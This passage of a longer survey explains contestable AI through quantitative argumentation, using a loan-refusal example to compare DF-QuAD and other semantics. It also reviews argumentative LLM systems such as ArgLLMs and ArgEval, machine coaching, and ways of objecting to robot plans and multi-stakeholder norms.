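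The theorems still hold, and Theorem 1 rules out the rating the user wants. But she can't express how much she dislikes the film by changing her preferences among these criteria. She would have to change a base score or add a criterion. Yin and colleagues reject both options for film recommendations because they regard the base scores as other people's reviews and think it is unclear where new arguments should come from. A system using their method should calculate the attainable range before asking someone what number she wants.

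### Changing the base scores instead

Yin and colleagues distinguish between changing an argument's base score, which alters how much one initially believes it, and changing a weight, which alters its relevance. The base score of "income unstable" is wrong if the applicant's income is stable, whereas the weight is wrong if her income is unstable but this matters less for someone who always pays on time.

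Kampik, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Change Explanations in Quantitative Argumentation*, define a strength change explanation as a set of new base scores that puts the final strengths of some arguments in a desired order. The user chooses the order and which arguments' base scores may change. In the paper's credit example, the bank accepts an application if the argument for acceptance ends up stronger than the one for rejection. The best explanation is the one with the smallest total change in base scores.

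The method can also handle a fixed cut-off by adding an unconnected argument with a base score of 0.5 and requiring "approve" to be at least as strong. Without the contract, the applicant could reach the cut-off through any of these changes.

| Base score | Present value | Value needed | Size of change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | 0.5 | 0.625 | 0.125 |
| Income unstable | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| No missed payments | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.2 |

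The smallest change is to give "approve" a higher base score, which means that the bank should have been more willing to lend to her. This doesn't give the bank any reason to change its decision. A designer can rule out this change by keeping the base score of "approve" fixed, but then the other two changes tie. Her contract is evidence for lowering the score of "income unstable", but the calculation doesn't include that evidence unless somebody adds it.

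A solution may not exist, for example when there is no path from the arguments that are allowed to change to the ones that need reordering. Kampik and colleagues tested a gradient search on random layered graphs with 59 to 104 arguments, generating 100 graphs for each of four structures. The search had to put the three or eight arguments in the last layer into a specified order.

| Base scores that could change | Success rate |
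|---|---|
| First layer only | 0–3% |
| Intermediate layers only | 24–87% |
| All layers | 99–100% |
| Selected layers, in graphs built to have a solution | 100% |

The first layer of a loan model would probably contain facts about the applicant, so the low success rate in the first row looks discouraging for someone who wants to correct her file. Kampik and colleagues give several possible reasons for the failures, including that no solution existed or the search got stuck.

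The DF-QuAD formula may provide another explanation. In the smallest structure, each argument in the third layer has 32 attackers and supporters in total, about half of each. If 16 attackers and 16 supporters all have a strength of 0.5, the product for each side is about 0.000015, and the difference is zero. The third layer then stays close to its base scores whatever happens in the first layer. An applicant could have the same problem in a dispute with many arguments on both sides, where correcting one might barely change the result.

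Whoever sets the base scores strongly influences the outcome, and there is no agreed way to set them. *Have You Been Convinced?* (2026), which applies gradual semantics to online discussions, calls the choice of initial strengths "critical yet underexplored". *ARGORA* (2026) sets base scores by averaging ratings for relevance, evidence and logic, and excludes scores of exactly 0 and 1 because extreme scores can leave attacks and supports with little effect.

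*Contestable Agents for Data Governance* (2026) proposes a system for reviewing metadata written by AI agents. The agent that writes an argument also assigns its base score. A bank that did the same would score its own arguments in the dispute. The paper describes argument strengths as "comparison scores, not calibrated probabilities". The strength of 0.61 in the applicant's case likewise doesn't mean that she has a 61 per cent chance of repaying the loan.

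### Whether the change is justified

Finding weights that produce a desired number solves the contestability problem, but it isn't evidence that anyone should adopt those weights, because both sides can do it. Theorem 2 applies to every attainable target, including one chosen by the bank. If the bank wanted a strength of 0.25, it could give unstable income full weight and her payment record only a quarter weight.

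Her contract raised the strength of "approve" from 0.40 to 0.61. The bank could get the same result without the contract by lowering the weight of unstable income to 0.3, since 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.18. An auditor who saw only the final strength couldn't tell whether a document had undermined the bank's claim about her income or somebody had decided to count the claim for less.

This objection matters less for films because the weights represent the user's own tastes. If she thinks a rating is too high, that is good evidence that the system is wrong about what she likes, and she doesn't have to justify her tastes. A mistake may waste her evening. Yin and colleagues designed their method for this kind of case, and describe contestable AI as aligning decisions with a user's subjective preferences. The choice among solutions still matters, because a low rating could mean that she dislikes the actors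 or the theme. The system might reach the right rating for this film and then recommend the wrong films.

In a loan decision, the weight given to unstable income reflects a lending policy or a belief about who repays. The applicant's wish for a loan is not evidence about either, and the bank bears the loss if she defaults, so she needs repayment data or a norm to support a different weight. Yin and colleagues also keep the set of arguments fixed, which makes sense if nobody knows where a new argument about a film would come from. In the loan case, the new argument comes from a document the applicant has, and the method would leave it out.

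The calculation can still help her work out what she has to prove. If her payments have full weight, "approve" reaches 0.5 when the weight of unstable income is two thirds or less. She could then look for evidence that people with unstable incomes and long records of punctual payment default less often than the bank's weight implies. Someone would have to judge that evidence by a standard outside the graph, such as the bank's aim of lending to people who will repay.

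Yin and colleagues warn that an operator could use their method to steer outcomes covertly. They suggest developing ways to track and expose changes to the weights, and studying which solutions users find intuitive or acceptable. Those studies could help in choosing between solutions for a film recommender. For a loan, the bank should also have to record the reason for each change, because no one could tell from a log of the numbers alone whether a change was a correction or a favour.

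### The choice of formula

Even if the applicant and the bank agreed on every argument, base score and weight, they could get different verdicts by using different semantics. Two common alternatives to DF-QuAD set E to the sum of the supporters' strengths minus the sum of the attackers'. They then apply different formulas to the base score b:

- Quadratic energy uses the same formulas as DF-QuAD, but replaces the size of E with E²/(1 + E²).
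- The Euler-based semantics sets the strength to 1 − (1 − b²)/(1 + b × eᴱ).

The following table shows all three applied to the loan case. The last column gives the base score "contract permanent" would need for "approve" to reach 0.5.

| Semantics | Strength without the contract | Strength with the contract | Score the contract needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| DF-QuAD | 0.400 | 0.610 | 0.33 |
| Quadratic energy | 0.481 | 0.499996 | 0.71 |
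| Euler-based | 0.468 | 0.483 | No score is enough |

The applicant gets the loan under DF-QuAD and narrowly misses it under quadratic energy. Under the Euler-based semantics, she would be refused even if the bank gave her contract a score of 1, because the contract could reduce "income unstable" only to about 0.48, which still outweighs her payment record.

*From User Preferences to Base Score Extraction Functions in Gradual Argumentation* (2026) finds the same pattern more generally. Under DF-QuAD, an attacker with a score close to 1 almost completely determines the result. Under quadratic energy, an attacker with a score of 1 halves its target's strength. The Euler-based semantics is the most conservative of the three.

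DF-QuAD seems the most suitable for a factual correction, because a contract that proves the applicant's income is stable should remove the bank's argument rather than halve it. A smaller effect may be more reasonable for a consideration that only makes default somewhat less likely. A single loan dispute can contain both kinds of argument, but each of these semantics applies one formula to all of them.

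General principles don't settle the choice between the three semantics either. All three leave an argument at its base score if it has no attackers or supporters. In graphs without loops, all three also ensure that strengthening an attacker never strengthens its target when the attack is the only path between them. *Argumentation for Common Ground* (2026) cites studies suggesting that semantics for QBAFs may match human reasoning, but such a match wouldn't show which formula a bank should use. As with a ranking of values, the applicant would need to be able to see and contest the bank's choice.

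### Attacks that form a loop

The strengths are easy to calculate in a graph without loops, by starting with the arguments that have no attackers or supporters and working forward. If there is a loop, the usual method starts from the base scores and updates all the strengths repeatedly until they stop changing, though they don't always stop.

The bank's outdated entry and the applicant's contract form a loop if each attacks the other. If both have a base score of 1, DF-QuAD gives each a new strength of 1 minus the other's current strength. Both fall from 1 to 0 in the first round, return to 1 in the second and keep alternating. Neither they nor any argument that depends on them reaches a final strength.

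Yin and colleagues report that a continuous version of the calculation, which changes the strengths gradually, has solved the problem in every known case. Here, it would give both arguments a strength of 0.5. The ordinary method would also converge, at about 0.47 for each argument, if both base scores were lowered to 0.9. Either way, the applicant's contract and the bank's outdated entry end up equally strong.

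The contestability problem and its theorems cover only graphs without loops, so a bank using them would have to remove one of the two attacks. The earlier calculation did this by letting her contract attack the bank's claim but not the reverse. If the bank instead kept only the attack from its file, it would decide the factual dispute in its own favour before calculating anything.

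## Correcting one case or the rule behind it

In the calculations so far, somebody had already written the arguments and chosen their scores. A large language model, a program that learns from text to predict what comes next, can do both jobs. A bank using one would not need staff to draw a graph for each applicant, but nobody would have checked the arguments and scores. An applicant who found a mistake could correct it in her own graph, but the correction could help the next applicant only if the system kept it and used it again.

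### When a language model writes the arguments

Freedman, Dejl and colleagues (2024), in *Argumentative Large Language Models for Explainable and Contestable Claim Verification*, introduced argumentative LLMs (ArgLLMs), which judge whether a claim is true in three steps:

1. A language model writes a short argument for the claim and another against it. In a deeper version, it also writes an argument for and an argument against each of those two.
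2. The model gives each argument a score for how likely it is to be valid.
3. DF-QuAD combines the scores, and the system labels the claim true if its final strength is above 0.5.

The claim needs a base score too. Freedman and colleagues either set it to 0.5 or asked the model to estimate it.

One of their examples is the claim that Kepler's works were once banned in Spain. The supporting argument scores 0.85 and the attacking argument 0.70. The claim ends with a strength of 0.75, so the system labels it true, whereas two ordinary ways of prompting a model gave the answer "false". Under DF-QuAD, a final strength of 0.75 means that the claim's base score was about 0.7. With a base score of 0.5, the same two arguments would have raised the claim's strength only to 0.575.

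They tested seven language models on three sets of 500 claims, half of them true. The sets covered common misconceptions, questions that need implicit reasoning, and medical exam questions. They compared ArgLLMs with three other methods: asking the model directly whether the claim was true, asking it for a confidence score, and chain-of-thought prompting, in which the model writes out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the percentage of correct answers for each method, averaged over the seven models. The ArgLLMs results are for the shallower version.

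| Method | Misconceptions | Implicit reasoning | Medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct question | 72 | 66 | 60 |
| Confidence score | 72 | 65 | 59 |
| Chain-of-thought | 74 | 68 | 62 |
| ArgLLM, claim starts at 0.5 | 67 | 60 | 55 |
| ArgLLM, model scores the claim | 74 | 66 | 58 |

Freedman and colleagues conclude that ArgLLMs perform about as well as chain-of-thought prompting. This is roughly true of the last row, but the arguments contribute little to that result. Asking the model for a confidence score and ignoring the arguments does almost as well, and accuracy drops by three to seven points when the claim starts at 0.5 and only the arguments can change its score. Most of the accuracy seems to come from the model's confidence in the claim, which the graph does not explain. All seven models are old. Freedman and colleagues also tested the larger GPT-4o on the medical claims, and it got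 85 per cent right when asked directly and 83 per cent with the best version of ArgLLMs.

They describe the graph as a faithful explanation because the verdict follows from it by a fixed formula. Chain-of-thought reasoning lacks this property, since a model can write out one line of reasoning and reach its answer in another way. But the graph doesn't show why the model gave an argument a score of 0.85 rather than 0.6. A user who disagrees with the score can replace it but can't find the mistake behind it.

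### What the guarantee covers

In another example, the system wrongly labels a claim false because of an attacking argument with a score of 0.9. A user notices that this argument is fallacious and lowers its score to 0.5, which changes the label to true.

Freedman and colleagues define two properties that a semantics should have if people are to contest verdicts this way. Both concern tree-shaped graphs, where each argument has exactly one path to the claim. An argument is "pro" if its path contains an even number of attacks and "con" if the number is odd. The applicant's contract is a pro argument because it attacks "income unstable", which attacks the claim "approve".

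- Base score contestability means that raising the base score of a pro argument never lowers the strength of the claim, and raising that of a con argument never increases it.
- Argument relation contestability means that adding a pro argument never lowers the strength of the claim, and adding a con argument never increases it.

DF-QuAD has both properties, so the applicant can't hurt her case by submitting her contract, but she may not help it either. Freedman and colleagues write in their introduction that changing the graph will have a measurable effect on the output, but the two properties allow the output to stay the same.

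Suppose the bank also attacks "approve" with the argument that the repayments would be too high, and gives this argument a score of 1. Under DF-QuAD, the strength of any other attacker then makes no difference, so "approve" stays at 0.20 even though her contract still weakens "income unstable".

Freedman and colleagues note that quadratic energy satisfies stricter versions of the properties, which require some movement in the right direction. That movement may be too small to change the decision, as in the earlier loan calculation, where the contract left "approve" just short of 0.5 under quadratic energy.

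The properties also hold for mistaken changes, such as lowering the score of a sound attacking argument. Freedman and colleagues planned to test the system with people but had not yet done so.

ArgRAG, a related system by Zhu and colleagues, searches a collection of texts for passages relevant to a claim, then builds a QBAF showing which passages support or attack it. *Neurosymbolic Retrievers for Retrieval-augmented Generation* (2026) criticises ArgRAG for treating each passage as a single argument. If a passage in a lending manual stated a rule and an exception, an applicant could not accept one and dispute the other. Vasileiou and colleagues say that both ArgRAG and ArgLLMs work only in constrained settings.

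Dejl, Williams and Toni (2026) point out in *Argumentation for Explainable and Globally Contestable Decision Support with LLMs* that both systems also limit people to local contestation. If the applicant corrects her graph, the bank may approve her loan, but the model will write a new graph for the next applicant and can repeat the mistake.

### General arguments with conditions

Dejl and colleagues' own system, ArgEval, writes its arguments once and reuses them. It starts from written policies, such as clinical guidelines, and prepares them in four steps:

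1. A language model goes through the policies passage by passage and lists the available options. It groups specific options under general ones and links each to the passages that mention it.
2. For each option, the model writes arguments for and against, and in a deeper version also arguments about those arguments. Each has a condition that describes the cases it applies to.
3. The model gives each argument a base score. It either scores the option as well or leaves it at 0.5.
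4. The model translates the conditions into a format that a program can check. It also compiles a shared list defining every fact that the conditions mention.

For each case, the model fills in these facts from the description. A program then deletes every argument whose condition the case doesn't meet, along with any arguments that depend on it. For example, one argument against brain surgery applies only if the tumour involves an area with an essential function, or if the patient scores below 50 on the Karnofsky scale, which rates how well a patient manages daily life. DF-QuAD then calculates a strength for each option.

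People can contest the list of options, the general graphs, the definitions of the facts and the facts recorded for one case. Only the last of these corrections is limited to that case. Suppose a bank's general graph contains two arguments about "approve". "Income unstable" (0.6) attacks it for anyone on a temporary contract, and "no missed payments" (0.4) supports it for anyone with five years of punctual payments. Evans and Ford have equally good payment records. Evans has a new permanent contract that the bank's file doesn't show, while Ford has a temporary contract that ends next month. The table gives the strength of "approve" for each of them.

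| Correction | The applicant | Evans | Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Correct the contract type in the applicant's case | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Define contract type as the contract held on the day of application | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Lower "income unstable" from 0.6 to 0.3 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.55 |

If the bank lends at 0.5, any of the three corrections gets the applicant her loan. The second also helps Evans if the bank collects current contracts. The third helps him too, but it makes the bank lend to Ford, whose income really is about to become uncertain. The applicant's case gives no reason to prefer the new definition to the lower score, so the bank has to look at other people's cases to choose.

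Dejl and colleagues call a method globally contestable if it has a mechanism that people can interpret faithfully, and contesting it over one case can produce a new version that performs better on other cases from the same distribution. Someone has to choose the measure of performance beforehand. The definition requires only that an improvement be possible, so a method can meet it even if many corrections make the mechanism worse. An overall measure can also improve while some people get worse decisions than before.

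### A test on brain tumour treatments

Dejl and colleagues tested ArgEval on glioblastoma, an aggressive brain tumour. They gave it four clinical guidelines, from which a language model extracted 179 treatments. They kept nine that appeared in at least three of the guidelines and were not combinations of other treatments.

They also created 360 patient descriptions from every combination of four ages, three results of a genetic test, five Karnofsky scores, three tumour locations and two sexes. For each patient, a set of rules labelled each treatment "recommended", "maybe recommended" or "not recommended", giving 3,240 labels. An oncologist helped with the rules and reviewed them. The test therefore measures agreement with an expert's rules about five facts for each patient. It doesn't measure performance on real medical notes, which contain many more facts, or the outcomes of real patients.

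Dejl and colleagues counted a strength of 0.5 to 1 as matching "recommended", 0.25 to 0.75 as matching "maybe recommended", and 0 to 0.5 as matching "not recommended". They made the ranges overlap to reflect uncertainty in medicine. But if the ranges include their end points, a system that gave every treatment exactly 0.5 would match every label. They also measured how well each system ranked the treatments, which would expose such a system.

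The researchers ran 16 variants of ArgEval, eight with each of two language models. For comparison, they had the language models score the treatments on their own, and adapted ArgLLMs to write a new graph for every patient and treatment. The table shows the percentage of matching labels.

| System | With gpt-oss-20b | With Qwen3-30B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain model | 87.8 | 86.3 |
| Adapted ArgLLMs | 84.3–86.8 | 82.2–86.2 |
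| ArgEval, treatment starts at 0.5 | 69.1–84.9 | 78.9–88.2 |
| ArgEval, model scores the treatment | 44.3–69.2 | 62.8–76.9 |

The best variant of ArgEval matched 88.2 per cent of the labels and ranked treatments better than either plain model. However, only two of the 16 variants matched more labels than the plain model they ran on, and the worst matched 44.3 per cent. A hospital would need its own set of labelled cases to choose a variant. One setting gave the model a template of questions to consider, such as whether the patient has any contraindications. With gpt-oss-20b, the template raised the match rate from 69.1 to 80.1 per cent in one variant and lowered it from 84.9 to 70.1 per cent in another.

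Letting the model score the treatment made the results worse, although letting it score the claim had improved ArgLLMs. ArgEval has to set the treatment's score before it has any information about the patient, and Dejl and colleagues suggest that a treatment with a high score may still be wrong for a particular patient. The overlapping ranges may also contribute, because a treatment that starts at 0.5 and has no arguments left after the deletions stays at 0.5, where it matches any label.

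ArgEval's main advantage was efficiency. Even the variant that generated the most text produced less than half as much as the less verbose plain model, because ArgEval did most of its processing before receiving any patient cases. Dejl and colleagues think this also explains why the results vary so much, since a flaw in a general graph affects every case that uses it.

### Contesting the recommendations for one patient

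Such a flaw also makes a correction valuable. To show this, Dejl and colleagues took a variant that matched 80.1 per cent of the labels and contested its results for one elderly patient with a tumour in the thalamus, deep in the brain. The system correctly recommended a short course of radiotherapy, but it ranked two unsuitable treatments, a longer course and surgery, above the drug temozolomide, which was a possible treatment.

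The graph for the longer course contained two arguments that elderly patients usually do better with the shorter course, but these were outweighed by four arguments that the longer course suits patients in good general condition. Dejl and colleagues raised the scores of the first two arguments a little and lowered the scores of the other four until the strength of the longer course fell just below 0.5.

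The graph for surgery already contained the right warnings, but the language model had not applied them to a tumour in the thalamus. Dejl and colleagues clarified the definitions of two facts without changing the arguments.

After these changes, the system matched 87.8 per cent of all labels, about 250 more than before. This shows that contesting one case can improve decisions about others, but it is a single demonstration under favourable conditions. A third of the constructed patients had a tumour in the thalamus, so clarifying the definitions could help many of them at once, but it would help fewer in a hospital where such tumours were rarer. The researchers who built the system also did the contesting, and they could compare its results with the correct labels.

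The gain brought this variant level with the plain model, which had matched 87.8 per cent without any corrections. Dejl and colleagues also give only totals, which don't show whether any patient's recommendation changed from right to wrong. A net gain of 250 could mean 250 improvements and no new errors, or 300 improvements and 50 new errors.

The correction to the longer course also depended on small score changes that moved a treatment across a boundary. In *Towards an Argumentative Foundation for Evaluative AI*, Yin, Miller and colleagues (2026) propose that small changes in evidence or weights should not cause large reversals in a ranking. They say it is unclear whether existing semantics ensure this.

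### Objections as lessons

A person can correct a system by telling it which reasons it should have used, rather than by changing numbers. *Machine Coaching* (Michael, 2019) describes an assistant that handles phone calls by following simple rules, one of which is that it may not interrupt its user during a meeting at work. When the assistant silences a call from the user's spouse, the user asks why, and the assistant lists the rules it applied. The user replies, "You may interrupt me when my spouse calls!" The assistant adds this as a new rule, which overrides the existing rules that conflict with it.

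Ordinary machine learning would have to infer the exception from the user's behaviour. This might take many calls, and the system could learn the wrong lesson. If the spouse happened to call only at night during a trip abroad, the system might drop its rule against interrupting the user at night and let every caller through.

In Michael's formal version, the system presents the rules behind each decision, and the person can make four kinds of objection.

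| Objection | What is wrong | How the system changes |
|---|---|---|
| Unrecognised | The system used a rule that the person doesn't hold | It removes the rule |
| Superfluous | A rule plays no part in any of the system's arguments | It removes the rule |
| Incomplete | The system left out a rule that the person relies on | It adds the rule, with priority over conflicting rules |
| Indefensible | The person has a counterargument that her own accepted arguments can't defeat | It adds the rules of that counterargument, with priority over conflicting rules |

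Michael proves that a system can learn efficiently from these objections. For any acceptable objection rate ε and probability of failure δ, the system has at least a 1 − δ chance of learning rules to which the person would object in at most a fraction ε of new cases. Learning time grows only polynomially with 1/ε, 1/δ, the size of the cases and the size of the person's set of rules.

The theorem guarantees that the system will agree with the coach, but the coach may be wrong. If a reviewer at the bank believed that mothers have high care-giving obligations, the system would learn that rule too. The proof also assumes a single coach whose answers always follow rules with a fixed order of priority. The formal version treats the facts of a case as indisputable, so the applicant could teach the system that a permanent contract means a stable income, but could not tell it that her own contract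 is permanent.

Michael elsewhere presents machine coaching as a way to support contestability by design. But in the 2019 paper he recommends it for repetitive everyday tasks that depend on personal preferences and where mistakes don't have critical consequences, so the recommendation doesn't readily extend to loans or cancer treatment.

Markos, Thoma and Michael (2022), in *Machine Coaching with Proxy Coaches*, tested the method with algorithms in place of human coaches. They explain that most people don't think in formal logic and would tire over many rounds, and that researchers can't look up the rules a person has in mind to check what the system has learned. They generated 132 artificial sets of rules and showed the coaches examples of decisions that followed from those rules. The coaches then advised a learner that started with no rules.

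One coach gave narrow advice, with rules that applied to few cases but were almost always right. The learner made almost no wrong predictions, but it often abstained because it had no rule for a case. Another coach gave broader advice. The learner abstained less and gave correct answers a little sooner, but it also made mistakes, most of which later advice corrected. Two other coaches chose their advice by different methods, and many of the resulting mistakes persisted. The learner usually needed about 10 to 20 pieces of advice to perform fairly well.

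The artificial rules were simpler than a lending policy, because none of them depended on another rule's conclusion. Even so, the experiment shows a trade-off that applies to objections too. If the bank learned only that people with permanent contracts, five years of punctual payments and no other debts have stable incomes, it would rarely be wrong, but it would help few other applicants. The broader rule that people with permanent contracts have stable incomes would help more applicants, but it would be wrong about some who are about to lose their jobs.

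Explanatory interactive learning, which Teso and Kersting proposed in 2019, can revise a model that has no readable rules. As Markos and colleagues describe it, a supervisor supplies a corrected decision or a corrected explanation, and the system uses it to create more training examples and train the model further. For instance, if a reviewer objected that a refusal depended on the applicant's postcode, the system might add copies of the application with different postcodes and the same correct decision. The objection can change how the model treats other people, but nobody can point to the part of the model that now contains it, so one would have to test the model to see whether it had stopped using postcodes.

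By contrast, corrections to a learned argumentation framework remain readable. In *Learning to Contest Argumentative Claims* (2025), cited by Dejl and colleagues, De Angelis, Proietti and Toni propose a form of global contestation for these frameworks. The frameworks consist of structured arguments, as in assumption-based argumentation, rather than arguments with numerical scores.

### How corrections go wrong

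A correction to the arguments may not help if the system has misread the case. Mirsky, Sreedharan and colleagues (2026) warn in *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* that formal guarantees depend on the system extracting arguments accurately and completely. An error like the one in the thalamus case is also hard to notice, because the program deletes the relevant warnings from that patient's graph. A reader would have to know about the missing arguments or compare the patient's graph with the general one.

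The person who objects may also be wrong, or may be right about her own case but propose too broad a rule. Michael accepts that rules based on a user's advice can cause later mistakes, as in his phone call example. The user complained about a call during a meeting, but the new rule also overrides the one against interruptions between midnight and six in the morning. A user who wanted to take the spouse's calls at work but not at three in the morning would have to object again. This is a small nuisance on a phone, but at a bank, an overly broad rule usually harms someone who didn't propose it and may never learn that it exists.

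When several people coach the same system, the order of their objections can matter. Suppose a reviewer teaches the bank's system that people in their probation period have unstable incomes. Later, the system learns from the applicant's case that people with permanent contracts have stable incomes. If the newer rule takes priority, anyone with a permanent contract who is still in probation now counts as having a stable income, and the reviewer's correction no longer protects the bank in those cases. A single consistent coach would notice the next such case and give the probation rule priority again. But applicants and the bank have conflicting interests, so they could keep overriding each other's corrections.

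An objection often doesn't specify how broadly the correction should apply. Mirsky and colleagues point out that feedback may concern one action, a mistaken inference about the person's goals, a general preference or the limits of acceptable help, and that a system shouldn't treat these as interchangeable. The applicant's letter might mean that her file is wrong, that the bank should update its employment data more often, or that an unstable income should count for less. She only needs her file corrected to get the loan, and she can't easily judge the other two changes because she doesn't know about Evans or Ford.

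The bank could therefore correct her case at once and test any general change separately before adopting it. With ArgEval, if the bank has stored the facts of its past cases, it can change a score and recalculate every verdict without running the language model again. If it changes the definition of a fact, it must run the model on the case descriptions again. The bank should list the decisions that change in each direction, since an average could hide the people whose outcomes get worse.

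Somebody then has to judge whether those changed decisions are better. Dejl and colleagues could count errors because they had a correct label for every patient and treatment. A bank knows whether the people it approved repaid, but usually not whether those it refused would have. It could estimate how many bad loans a stricter rule would have prevented, but its own records contain much less evidence about how many good customers a more lenient rule would have gained.

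## Objecting to an agent's plan or action

The loan applicant could object only after the bank had refused her. When an AI system plans a series of actions, such as a robot's route, people can sometimes object in time to change the plan. The objector may also have no dealings with the system, unlike the applicant, who chose to approach the bank. For example, a delivery robot can disturb someone who has ordered nothing and doesn't know who runs it.

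### Turning a question into a constraint

A planner is a program that searches for a sequence of actions leading from a starting state to a goal at low cost. Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, let people question a plan by asking "Why this rather than that?" Their method has four steps:

1. The user asks a question that names an alternative.
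2. The system turns the alternative into a constraint.
3. It adds the constraint to the planning problem.
4. The planner solves the restricted problem, and the user compares the new plan with the original.

If Π is the original problem and φ the constraint, Π × φ is the restricted problem. Every plan that solves Π × φ also solves Π and satisfies φ. After comparing the plans, the user can add another constraint or go back and try a different one.

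In one example, two warehouse robots called Tom and Jerry have to move two pallets. The best plan takes 20.003 units of time, and Jerry moves both pallets. A user might ask why Tom doesn't load the second pallet, since he visits its shelf early in the plan. To make Tom do so, the method adds a new fact to the goal, which becomes true only when he loads that pallet. The new plan takes 23.502 units, so the user learns that the suggestion would make the plan about 3.5 units longer.

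Krarup and colleagues chose this form of question after a study in which 15 people asked 168 questions about plans from three scenarios. Of these, 157 began with "why", six with "what" and five with "how". Seven templates, all comparing the plan with an alternative, covered 151 of the questions. The most common, with 75 questions, was why the plan included a particular action. However, the participants already knew the planning problem well, and people unfamiliar with it might first ask what the robot is doing. Krarup and colleagues report that a second user study demonstrated the benefits of the whole method.

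### A robot at the door

Suppose a robot delivers parcels on a housing estate, and its fastest route takes 10 minutes and passes a resident's door at 2 a.m. She asks why it passes at night rather than only by day. Her question fits the template for actions outside a given time window, and the resulting constraint lets the robot pass her door only between 7 a.m. and 10 p.m. The fastest route that satisfies it takes 13 minutes, so the dispute is now whether her claim to a quiet night outweighs three extra minutes.

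If the restricted plan had also taken 10 minutes, the operator could have avoided her door without losing any time. If it had taken less, that would have proved that the original plan was not the fastest available, because a constraint can only remove plans. If the planner had found no plan, she would have learned little, because planners sometimes fail to find plans that exist.

The planner can't determine whether three extra minutes is too much, because it minimises only travel time. Suppose the operator adds a penalty of w minutes for each door the robot passes at night. The total to minimise is then 10 + w for the original route and 13 for the detour, so the detour is better if w is more than 3. To set w, the operator needs a reason from outside the plan, which might come from a local noise rule or a precedent. If the operator already accepts a five-minute detour around a hotel that complained,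 it would struggle to justify refusing the resident a three-minute one.

So far, the detour has passed nobody else's door. Suppose instead that it passes two.

| Route | Minutes | Doors passed at night | Cost with the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10 | 1 | 10 + w |
| Detour | 13 | 2 | 13 + 2w |
| Around the whole estate | 16 | 0 | 16 |

The detour takes longer than the original route and disturbs more people, so it is now worse whatever the penalty. The operator should keep the original route if w is below 6 and send the robot around the estate if it is above 6. The resident's constraint covered only her own door, so the comparison of 10 with 13 left out two neighbours. They had not objected because no robot had passed them yet.

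A planner can also satisfy a constraint in a way that defeats its purpose. Krarup and colleagues describe a user who asks why Tom doesn't prepare shelf 4 for a pallet. In the new plan Tom prepares the shelf, but neither robot uses it. They therefore offer a stricter constraint, which requires the action to be part of a chain of actions that achieves a goal. The planner meets it by having Tom put a pallet down on shelf 4 and pick it up again, which raises the plan's cost from 23.004 to 29.003. A delivery robot might likewise wait under the resident's window until 7 a.m. and then pass her door, so she would have to object again.

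She might prefer to complain about the noise, but she can do so only if the planning problem includes a fact for noise, because the method requires the objector and the planner to share a vocabulary of actions, facts and objects. Without that fact, she can ask for a different route or time, but the planner will never produce a plan in which the robot drives slowly past her door. The constraint also applies only to the current problem, so the robot may return the next night unless the operator makes the constraint a standing rule.

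Krarup and colleagues designed the process for someone who has the plan, understands the planning problem and can decide which plan to adopt. The resident has none of these advantages. The operator would have to show her the route in time to object, give her a way to question it and adopt a rule for deciding the dispute. Otherwise she could learn what the operator would have to give up for her to have a quiet night, and the operator could still keep the original route.

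### Norms that stand in for absent people

An agent may also have to act too quickly for anyone to object. *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent* (2026) notes that stakeholders can't send it their views through a messaging application when it has to reason in real time. *The Jiminy Advisor* (Liao, Pardo and colleagues, 2023) therefore collects people's norms beforehand. Its advisor represents each stakeholder as a set of norms and turns those norms into arguments when a morally sensitive situation arises.

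Some norms create obligations, some classify facts and some permit exceptions. An observed fact defeats any classification or obligation that it contradicts. Classifications and permissions defeat obligations, but not vice versa.

The main example is a smart speaker that has picked up signs of a grave danger to society. Its stakeholders are the law, the user and the manufacturer, which is registered in Norway.

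| Stakeholder | Norms |
|---|---|
| Law | The device should comply with the law. A company doing business in Norway must comply with the GDPR, the EU's data protection law. |
| User | A device that collects data should protect privacy. A device that finds a grave danger should report it. |
| Manufacturer | A device that finds a grave danger should collect data without permission. A company registered in Norway counts as doing business there. |

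Liao and colleagues stipulate which obligations conflict. Protecting privacy conflicts with reporting the danger, collecting data without permission and complying with the law. Collecting data without permission also conflicts with complying with the law and with the GDPR. The advisor treats these conflicts as attacks and computes preferred extensions, as in Dung's frameworks. It has up to four levels and can stop at the first one where the remaining obligations don't conflict.

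| Level | What the advisor considers | Surviving obligations |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Each stakeholder separately | Law: comply with the law. User: protect privacy. Manufacturer: collect data without permission. |
| 2 | All their arguments together | Either collect data and report the danger, or protect privacy |
| 3 | Arguments that combine norms from different stakeholders | Either comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger, or collect data and report it, or protect privacy and comply with the GDPR |
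| 4 | Rules that rank the stakeholders | Comply with the law and the GDPR and report the danger |

At the third level, the manufacturer's norm about registration and the law's norm about business in Norway together produce a new argument for complying with the GDPR, which makes the dilemma worse by adding a third option. The fallback rules at the fourth level then resolve the dilemma by ranking the law above the manufacturer, because the speaker collects data, and above the user, because the speaker has found a danger.

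In a variant of the example, combining norms resolves the dilemma without any ranking. The law no longer mentions the GDPR but permits companies doing business in Norway not to protect users' privacy. Together, this permission and the manufacturer's norm about registration defeat the user's argument for privacy, though neither would have been enough alone. Liao and colleagues suggest that stakeholders might agree to stop at the earliest level that resolves everything, partly to avoid combinations like this one.

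The stipulated conflicts matter as much as the norms. It is odd that protecting privacy conflicts with complying with the law but not with complying with the GDPR, which exists to protect personal data. The final recommendation is to obey the GDPR while refusing to protect the user's privacy. Liao and colleagues claim only to have built a system in which people can specify and discuss their recommendations, not to have solved the moral dilemma. Even so, a user contesting the outcome would do well to start with the list of conflicts, which all the stakeholders share.

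The outcome also depends on whether there is a danger. If the speaker had established that there was none, another fallback rule would have ranked the user above the law, and the advisor would have recommended protecting privacy and complying with the GDPR. The example treats the danger as an observed fact, which no argument can defeat. If the speaker had mistaken a crime drama on television for a real plot, the user could not contest the mistake. Liao and colleagues made this choice for brevity. If the system treated the danger as a classification instead, people could debate it.

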